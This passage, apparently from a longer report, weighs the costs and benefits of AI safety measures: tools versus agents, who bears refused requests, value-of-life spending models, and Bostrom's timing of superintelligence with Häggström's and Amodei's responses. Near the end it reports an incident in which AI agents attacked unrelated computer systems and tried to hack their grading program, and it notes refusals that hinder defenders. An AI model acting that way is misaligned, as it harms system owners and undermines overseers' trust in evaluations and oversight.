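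Aguirre's rule would allow some agents that Bengio's design excludes, such as one that only designs proteins and so is not general. Bengio's system could be general because it would not be an agent. In a later essay series, discussed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Aguirre adds legal liability, limits on access and external guardrails to his case for tools.

The main dispute is over how much of the benefit would survive, and what agents achieved in 2026 makes it harder to believe that the loss would be small. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source tools for designing proteins and asked it for molecules that would bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Mythos 5.1 also made seven AI models used in biology run up to 2.5 times as fast. It did this in days, while a team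 of specialists would normally need weeks, and academic laboratories often can't afford such work. Fable 5.1 made a new map of a third of Venus from radar images more than 30 years old.

Supporters of tools can reply that some of this value did not come from autonomy. The protein project relied on specialized design programs, which are tools in Aguirre's sense, and people chose the targets and tested the results. A skilled biologist using those programs and a system that answers questions well might have found many of the same molecules, though more slowly.

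Suppose a job takes a team 20 days unaided, 8 days with a tool and 2 days with an agent. The agent saves 18 days and the tool saves 12, so the tool keeps two-thirds of the benefit. But if the team can't spare 8 days, it will do the job only with an agent, and the tool keeps none of the benefit. The share kept depends on how much of an agent's value comes from work that people would otherwise leave undone. Anthropic's examples don't show how large that part is, because none compares an agent with an expert using a non-agentic model. Such a comparison would be possible, and it would be better evidence than either side's predictions.

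Whatever its exact size, the share of benefits kept without general agents will probably fall if developers keep improving agents. A person who has to approve or perform every step can't speed up much, while agents keep getting faster and working for longer. A loss of a third would already be far larger than the 8% gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so a rule against general agents would have to reduce risk much more to be justified.

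Whether a system is a tool or an agent also depends partly on what people connect it to. If someone connects a question-answering system to software that carries out whatever it recommends, the combination acts like an agent. A rule would therefore have to cover how people use such a system as well as how developers build it.

Bengio and his colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Society would then keep most of what agents can do. Like a classifier, the guardrail would require extra computation and block some harmless actions by mistake. Safety would also depend on how well it recognizes danger, which would not be the case in a world without general agents.

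### Who loses the benefit

An average can make the loss from a safety measure look tiny when a few people bear nearly all of it. For example, a model might have 1,000 users who value it equally, ten of them biologists. If a classifier takes away 60% of the model's value to the biologists and nothing from the others, the average loss is 0.6%, so the retained share is 99.4%. If a vetting programme then restores full access for eight of the biologists, the retained share rises to 99.88%, but the other two are no better off.

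These users have the kind of individual complaint that matters in Scanlon's theory. Their complaint counts against a wider safety margin than necessary and against slow or careless vetting, but it isn't strong enough to rule out a precaution against a catastrophe that could kill the biologists along with everyone else. A company may not notice the problem, since ten unhappy customers in a thousand barely affect its income.

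Some of the loss also falls on people who never use the model. Patients are worse off if a drug takes longer to develop, or if their hospital's security team can't get help during an attack. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can choose models without safeguards, while defenders usually have to use what their employer approves. A refusal that hinders only the defender makes everyone who relies on her less safe, so part of the loss should be counted as added risk.

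The public benefits from these safeguards, and it is unfair to leave the burden with the few people whose work resembles an attacker's. Developers can reduce this unfairness by telling users when a safeguard is triggered, offering quick appeals, and making vetting free and open to small organizations and foreign applicants. Governments could help by confirming who is a licensed researcher or runs a hospital network, as the American government has begun to do with Anthropic's programme for life scientists.

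## Putting a value on the reduction in risk

A safeguard costs money or makes the technology less useful, but it lowers people's chance of dying. To compare the two, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided.

Suppose 10,000 people each face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average this would prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. This doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that amount. Economists estimate such values by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets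 and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs.

Cutting every American's chance of death by one in a million would prevent an average of 330 deaths in a population of 330 million, a benefit worth about $4.7 billion. An AI safeguard that cost Americans $1 billion in fees and lost usefulness would break even if it cut everyone's chance of death by about one in 4.7 million.

### A $400 billion programme

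Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new germs, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion. Their calculation has five steps:

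1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since fewer than 9 billion people will be alive, each American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
2. They assume that the programme cuts the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of death then falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average.
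4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting it by 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance prescribes, leaves $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

Discounting makes later benefits count for less, because people could invest the money in the meantime and usually prefer benefits sooner. With discounting, the programme still returns about $1.60 for every dollar spent. It would break even if it reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.062 percentage points, which is about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing one.

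Shulman and Thornley chose these assumptions to be cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, and they also calculate the result with the government's main 2021 value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%:

| Assumptions | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| Cautious case | $1.60 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | $8.10 |
| A life is worth $11.8 million instead of $7 million | $2.70 |
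| Discount rate of 3% instead of 7% | $2.40 |
| All three changes together | $20.10 |

These figures leave out everyone outside the United States. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would fail the cautious test for the United States alone, but it could pass the test for a group of countries that shared the cost.

The margin is smaller under a standard from medicine, which puts a dollar value on a year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite, it is worth half as much, and the programme as a whole fails the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s.

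The largest change in the table comes from the assumed fall in risk, and that assumption is a judgment. To defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about. They find it plausible that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000.

The 0.5-point reduction is harder to accept. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The programme would have to remove more than a quarter of that ten-year risk. Yet over nine-tenths of the spending they itemize goes to biological threats, and Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is only about 0.3% per decade.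 Even if the programme prevented every such pandemic, its nuclear and AI work, which they expect to cost up to $20 billion, would have to cut the risk by the other 0.2 points. Shulman and Thornley do think the pandemic risk is higher than 0.3%, because Ord counts only disasters from which humanity never recovers.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one programme is worth its cost. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the budget should be. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and at the end of a period of some years AI either kills everyone or doesn't. They should keep adding to the safety budget until another dollar would do more good as consumption. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

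s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. For the risk itself, he uses 1% over the next two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 a year, or about 180 years of consumption. The product is

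0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. His full model assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk. As Jones puts it in slides from August 2025, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If the danger is ten years away, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year until then, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

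| Assumption changed | Lower value | Best spending, % of GDP | Higher value | Best spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any safety spending (baseline 1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
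| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. More effective spending can also lower the best budget, because it takes less money to remove most of the avoidable risk.

The best budget is zero if even the first dollar does too little good. In Jones's approximation, that happens when

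share removed by a year's GDP × years × value of the removable risk < 1.

With the baseline figures, the removable risk is worth about 0.6 years of GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs. These results depend on the ranges he chose. For instance, he assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, and he had no data to support that choice.

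### The same model in dollars

The baseline budget looks much worse in dollars. American GDP is about $86,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $136,000. That would cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or roughly a quarter of the cost.

The reason appears to be that the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. If all ten years count on both sides, even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents, and the best budget in the baseline case is zero. The rough formula has a similar problem. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 per person in total. Spread over a decade, that is 0.18% a year.

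Even with this correction, spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026) that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion. At $10 million per life, spending $310 billion breaks even if it cuts each American's chance of death by about 0.009 percentage points, or one in 11,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would cut that chance by only 0.0035 points, too little to break even. At the rate Shulman and Thornley assume in their cautious case, the cut would be about 0.043 points, well above the break-even level, at least before discounting.

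The two papers therefore differ widely on how much spending reduces risk. Each dollar reduces the chance of catastrophe more than twenty times as much in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case as in Jones's baseline, and more than a hundred times as much in their preferred estimate. By comparison, the official range for the value of a life in 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and changing the discount rate from 7% to 3% raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by less than half. No other assumption matters as much as how far spending lowers risk, and neither paper measures this effect.

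Part of the gap may arise because Shulman and Thornley selected promising projects in three fields, while Jones considers budgets of trillions of dollars for AI alone. The first few billion dollars should do more good per dollar than the average, because people can choose the best projects first. Jones's model hardly allows for this, since its first trillion dollars lowers the risk by only slightly more than its second. His baseline is therefore probably too pessimistic about a small programme, although this doesn't show that Shulman and Thornley's figure is right.

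Tests can provide better evidence on parts of the question. A company can measure how many jailbreak attempts a classifier blocks, as Anthropic did, and a health agency can measure how early a wastewater network detects a new germ. To calculate the reduction in risk, someone must still estimate how many of those blocks or early warnings would prevent a lesser harm from becoming a catastrophe.

### If the risk estimates are wrong

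No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can work out the risk from past frequencies. Forecasts vary widely. In a survey that Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Their figure for the next decade assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the century, though they allow that much of it may come later.

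These errors affect their calculation less than it seems, because it uses the reduction in risk and not the total. The total only limits how large the reduction can be. If the true risk for the decade is 1.85%, a programme that cuts it by 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of it. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the same cut would remove more than half of it, which is much harder to believe. Someone sceptical about the risk should therefore be more doubtful about the reduction too, but need not reject every measure.

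Some measures are also worth their cost without any forecast of an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year. Cutting that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year (0.2% of $16 trillion), which is more than the pandemic part of their programme would cost. They think its measures could easily achieve this. The size of the reduction is still a judgment, but the 1% risk is based on history. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so this argument doesn't support the AI part of the programme.

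Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, so Jones suggests that they might spend at least as much on AI risks that many experts consider larger. He grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death once a danger has arrived, but not how much safety they could buy beforehand.

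### When there are several catastrophes

Assessing each catastrophe separately can be a mistake, even with perfect estimates. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters that will certainly happen at a known future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the later date.

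In Martin and Pindyck's example, people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either disaster. Preventing each one costs 35%, so by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, both are worth preventing. But people are better off preventing only one. On a welfare scale where numbers closer to zero are better, preventing neither scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73 and preventing one scores −4.62. Paying to prevent the first disaster leaves people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the second, less than the 35% it costs.

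But a second threat can also make people willing to give up more to prevent the first. They would give up 33% to prevent one disaster if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other threatened as well. Losing consumption hurts more when people already expect to be poor. An analyst who studies one catastrophe alone can therefore underestimate the value of preventing it and still recommend too much spending in total.

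Martin and Pindyck try their method on seven dangers, using figures they call speculative. Preventing all seven would be better than preventing none, but preventing only some of them would be better still. The best set depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At one plausible rate, society should prevent a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At a higher rate, it should also prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism or storms.

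The problem largely disappears for small projects. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary rule works if the projects hardly affect the economy as a whole and there aren't too many of them. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of American GDP, so Americans could pay for it without becoming noticeably poorer. Most safeguards in laboratories and AI companies would cost even less.

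The objection has more force against budgets as large as Jones's. His model accounts for people missing each dollar more as they give up more of their income, but he calculates the budget for AI alone. In a later paper that also counts deaths, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2021) find that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Simply adding that to 15.8% for AI and a further share for nuclear war would be a mistake.

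Measures can also overlap in what they prevent, so each removes less risk when others are already in place. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, engineered germs have a 1% chance of ending civilization. Safer research and a monitoring network would each reduce that chance by half a percentage point if adopted alone, but whichever was adopted second would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

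### Why future generations are left out

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often treat this as the greatest part of the loss, but both papers leave it out of their main calculations.

Shulman and Thornley do so because they want an argument that democratic governments can use. Many citizens don't believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Governments that did accept this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. A government that tried this would soon lose most of its voters' support. Under cost-benefit analysis, citizens rarely have to pay much more than the protection is worth to them, and American agencies already use the method. In the cautious case,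 about 80% of the programme's benefit, worth $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and this alone is more than the programme's cost.

A longtermist can reply that caring about future people need not lead to such extremes. A government could care equally about present and future people and still limit what it takes from those alive now. But an official can't work out from such a limit how much to pay for a given reduction in risk.

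Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments would lose little by leaving future people out of the calculation. The best projects for preventing extinction, such as AI safety research and disease monitoring, already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test, and they expect further spending to achieve much less. That expectation also depends on how far spending lowers risk. They make an exception for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, because these would save few people alive today. They argue that governments should pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want to help future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

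Jones leaves future generations out partly because deciding how much their welfare should count raises difficult philosophical questions. He also wants to show that people would spend heavily on safety from self-interest alone. When he adds one future generation as large as the present population, the best safety budget in his model rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

However, counting future people doesn't always make a measure overwhelmingly valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, reducing the risk in just one century achieves less than people expect. The people saved would probably have few descendants, because a later disaster would be likely to end humanity.

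His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of surviving this century is v ÷ r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries' worth of value, and at 2% it is fifty. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of this century's risk. At 20%, it adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. At 2%, it adds 0.2 points, worth 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 centuries. So the measure is no more valuable when the risk is higher. A measure that instead removes one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much at 20% risk as at 2%.

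The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.1 centuries. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

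Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass. He finds little evidence that humanity is becoming wise enough to control its technologies, and points out that colonies on other planets would offer little protection against engineered germs or hostile AI. But he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could make the world safe. Commenters on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper objected that this possibility is the main reason many people expect the danger to be temporary. One also asked what could keep the risk at 10% per century forever, once people had built defences against every known threat. Others replied that nobody has shown that AI would remove nearly all risk permanently.

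This dispute matters for arguments that rely on the enormous value of the distant future. It matters much less for Shulman and Thornley's calculations or Jones's, and Thorstad accepts that his argument does little to weaken the case for measures that are worth their cost for people alive today. If a 40-year-old would otherwise live another 40 years, a continuing 1.85% risk of extinction per decade shortens their expected remaining life by only about 4%.

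## Counting the benefits lost to delay

Delaying a technology postpones its benefits but may reduce their total very little. If advanced AI would benefit humanity for 1,000 years, starting one year late would keep 99.9% of the total. But people who die during that year lose everything AI would have given them. Slowing down may therefore preserve nearly all the long-run benefits and still deprive people alive today of a great deal.

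The dispute is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Supporters hope it will cure most diseases and perhaps ageing, while critics fear it will kill everyone. If both outcomes are possible, launching it early could kill everyone, but delay could leave many people to die of causes it would have prevented.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die in surgery, but will probably die within months without it. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

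His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. (World life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.)
2. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.
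3. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.
4. So it raises life expectancy if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% depends on the enormous gain in the second step. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the acceptable risk would rise to 67%.

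Neither figure means that a 33% or 97% risk is acceptable when people can wait. A patient who would accept a dangerous operation today should still postpone it if he is likely to live until next week, when a better surgeon arrives. The benefits of superintelligence justify only the risk that people can't avoid by launching later.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore also calculates the best launch date. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the starting risk is p and it falls continuously at a yearly rate r, the delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

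delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1 in 40, and m₁ is the chance afterwards, 1 in 1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
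| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If a launch has a 20% risk of failure and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the delayed launch. An immediate launch would have been 80% likely to succeed, so the wait also lowers each person's chance of benefiting by about two points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

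Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, the technology is soon safe enough to launch, and when it is very slow, people die during a delay that barely reduces the risk. If waiting brought no safety gain at all, people would live longer on average if the technology were launched immediately, even at a 95% risk.

Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good as it is now, the best delay at the same discount rate is zero, because discounting also makes people less willing to wait for the better life.

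Bostrom also expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they release it, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He guesses that this burst would last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of some months or a few years at that stage. It may even be worth speeding up earlier work to get there sooner, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would otherwise have been ready after five years, the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years, including the pause.

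Basing the launch date on test results would be better still. Bostrom simulates developers who don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as they improve it. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. His simulated tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, both of which are very large.

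Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, for several reasons. His models count only people alive now and treat the launch as a single event whose date somebody can choose. In reality nobody has that control, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A pause could also become permanent, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who stands by cold water and keeps deciding to go in a little later.

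### What six weeks would have to achieve

A simpler calculation, using actual deaths, is enough to judge a short delay. Assume that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived:

1. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-week delay costs about 7.1 million lives.
2. That is about 0.09% of the 8.3 billion people alive.
3. Extinction would kill all of them, and both groups would lose the same very long lives.
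4. So the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 1,200.

A one-year delay costs about 62 million lives, so it must cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points.

Bostrom's model requires a larger reduction in risk to justify a delay. For a small starting risk, a six-week delay must cut it by 0.28 percentage points and a one-year delay by about 2.4. The requirement is higher because he assumes a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. He chose that rate because it gives a realistic average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths come mostly in old age. A typical 30-year-old has about 40 years left and is very unlikely to die this year. Only about 1 person in 130 dies each year, so during a short delay more than three times as many people die in the model as in reality.

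This changes the recommended delay considerably. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months, but with a yearly death rate of 0.75% it gives about 11 years. Eight months is much too short, though 11 years is somewhat too long because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they grew older.

Superintelligence might not end all deaths, in which case a much smaller reduction in extinction risk could offset the harm of delay. Suppose it prevented one death in ten and gave each person saved ten more years. A six-week delay would lose about 7 million years of life, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of 8.3 billion people, or 332 billion years in total. The delay would then save as many years as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 46,000.

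Benefits other than longer life also count. If AI made everyone's life 10% better but no longer, a six-week delay would cost each person the equivalent of about four days, out of 44 years' worth that extinction would take away. The table compares the four cases:

| What superintelligence would do | Break-even reduction for six weeks (percentage points) | For one year |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | 0.09 | 0.75 |
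| End nearly all deaths, with Bostrom's constant death rates | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| Prevent one death in ten, adding ten years each time | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Make every life 10% better but no longer | 0.03 | 0.2 |

Slow clinical trials don't much reduce the number of lives lost to delaying an AI's launch. If cures arrived ten years after the launch, a launch six weeks late would bring them six weeks late too, and about as many people would die in those weeks as if the cures had been due at launch. Fewer lives would be lost only if researchers could make up the lost time, or if weaker AI would have found the same cures.

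### When more growth is worth less

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models how long a planner should run AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified version with illustrative figures shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. At first, people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Running AI for another year raises consumption in every later year by 10%. The 1% risk of losing each of those years is as bad as losing 6% of that year's consumption (1% × 6). The gain is larger, so people should continue.

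But a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected harm from the risk then equals the benefit from growth. If another 10% of consumption always adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of about 33%. If the wellbeing added by another 10% halves each time consumption doubles, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%.

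Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces deaths. A rich person may gain little from another pay rise, but still has a great deal to gain from living longer. Bostrom's case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medical benefits than on economic ones.

### Who pays for the wait

A delay affects people very differently, and an average death rate leaves this out. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so for her own sake she should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. A patient with a 50% chance of dying within the year would need a cut of up to 50 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as some theories of justice do, would also make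 the best launch date earlier.

He rejects the view that someone who has reached about 70 has had a full life, and that governments should therefore give priority to young people, who would prefer to wait. His reason is that old age might no longer mean illness and loneliness. Even now, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

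The dying patient has a strong complaint against delay, at least in theories that compare complaints one person at a time. Waiting may mean that she loses an even chance of rescue, while it removes only a small risk for each other person. But waiting does not cause her disease, whereas launching endangers everybody. If the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them, as many people believe, her need does not entitle the developer to put the rest of humanity at risk. The surgery comparison misses this difference because a heart patient accepts the danger only for himself.

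Olle Häggström, who had argued that AI companies need the public's consent, makes a similar point in *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom. He objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom calculates what would be good for people, but even a correct calculation would not show that a company may decide for them.

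Häggström also argues that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in the model. He says most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom partly allows for this. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and in some of his models each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

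But the adjustment, whose size he takes from health economics, is small. It still implies that a person would give up 40 certain years for a 7% chance of living 1,400 years and a 93% chance of dying immediately. Hardly anyone would take that bet. People's reluctance might be a mistake, since nobody has experienced such a long life, but a government would need more than a formula to justify overruling it.

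Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and promises to consider them later. Häggström thinks this is no excuse, because policymakers may act on the first half of the analysis before the second half exists. Counting future people would change the result. If humanity could otherwise benefit from superintelligence for 10,000 years, a one-year delay would lose 0.01% of the total, so it would be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, when future people are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

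Waiting would still put future people at some risk, because other dangers remain in the meantime. Toby Ord estimates that engineered pandemics carry an average risk of about 0.03% a year. If superintelligence would have removed that danger, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.04 percentage points in total to be worthwhile for them. This is still only about a twentieth of the cut needed to make the delay worthwhile for people alive today.

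### Pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for gains in the capability of frontier models to be slowed, but not halted, so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

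Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he believes that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

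Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about making later systems safe. Current models can teach them much more, and he believes that even one or two extra years before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom agrees that a delay is most useful when researchers have the right systems to study, but he would mostly wait to slow down until the final system exists, while Amodei wants to slow down now.

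The break-even figures show that Amodei's claim depends on how likely extinction is, how much of that risk a delay would remove, and how many deaths AI would prevent. If superintelligence would end all deaths, a two-year delay would mean the deaths of about 1.5% of humanity. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can easily accept the delay, because it needs to remove only about a seventh of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the delay isn't worth it even if it removes the risk entirely. But if AI would prevent only one death in ten, as in the third row of the table, even someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept the delay, provided it removed at least a twenty-fifth of the risk.

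On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he said that the delay of at least six weeks was not a response to any incident, and that it had helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

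The company will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a new, more advanced model to improve the next generation. According to the Japanese news site Mynavi News, smaller research projects continue during the wait, and staff can use the new model for safety and security research in that time once they have found it safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, 60 to 90 days, after a large gain in capability, and to let a government agency extend that wait.

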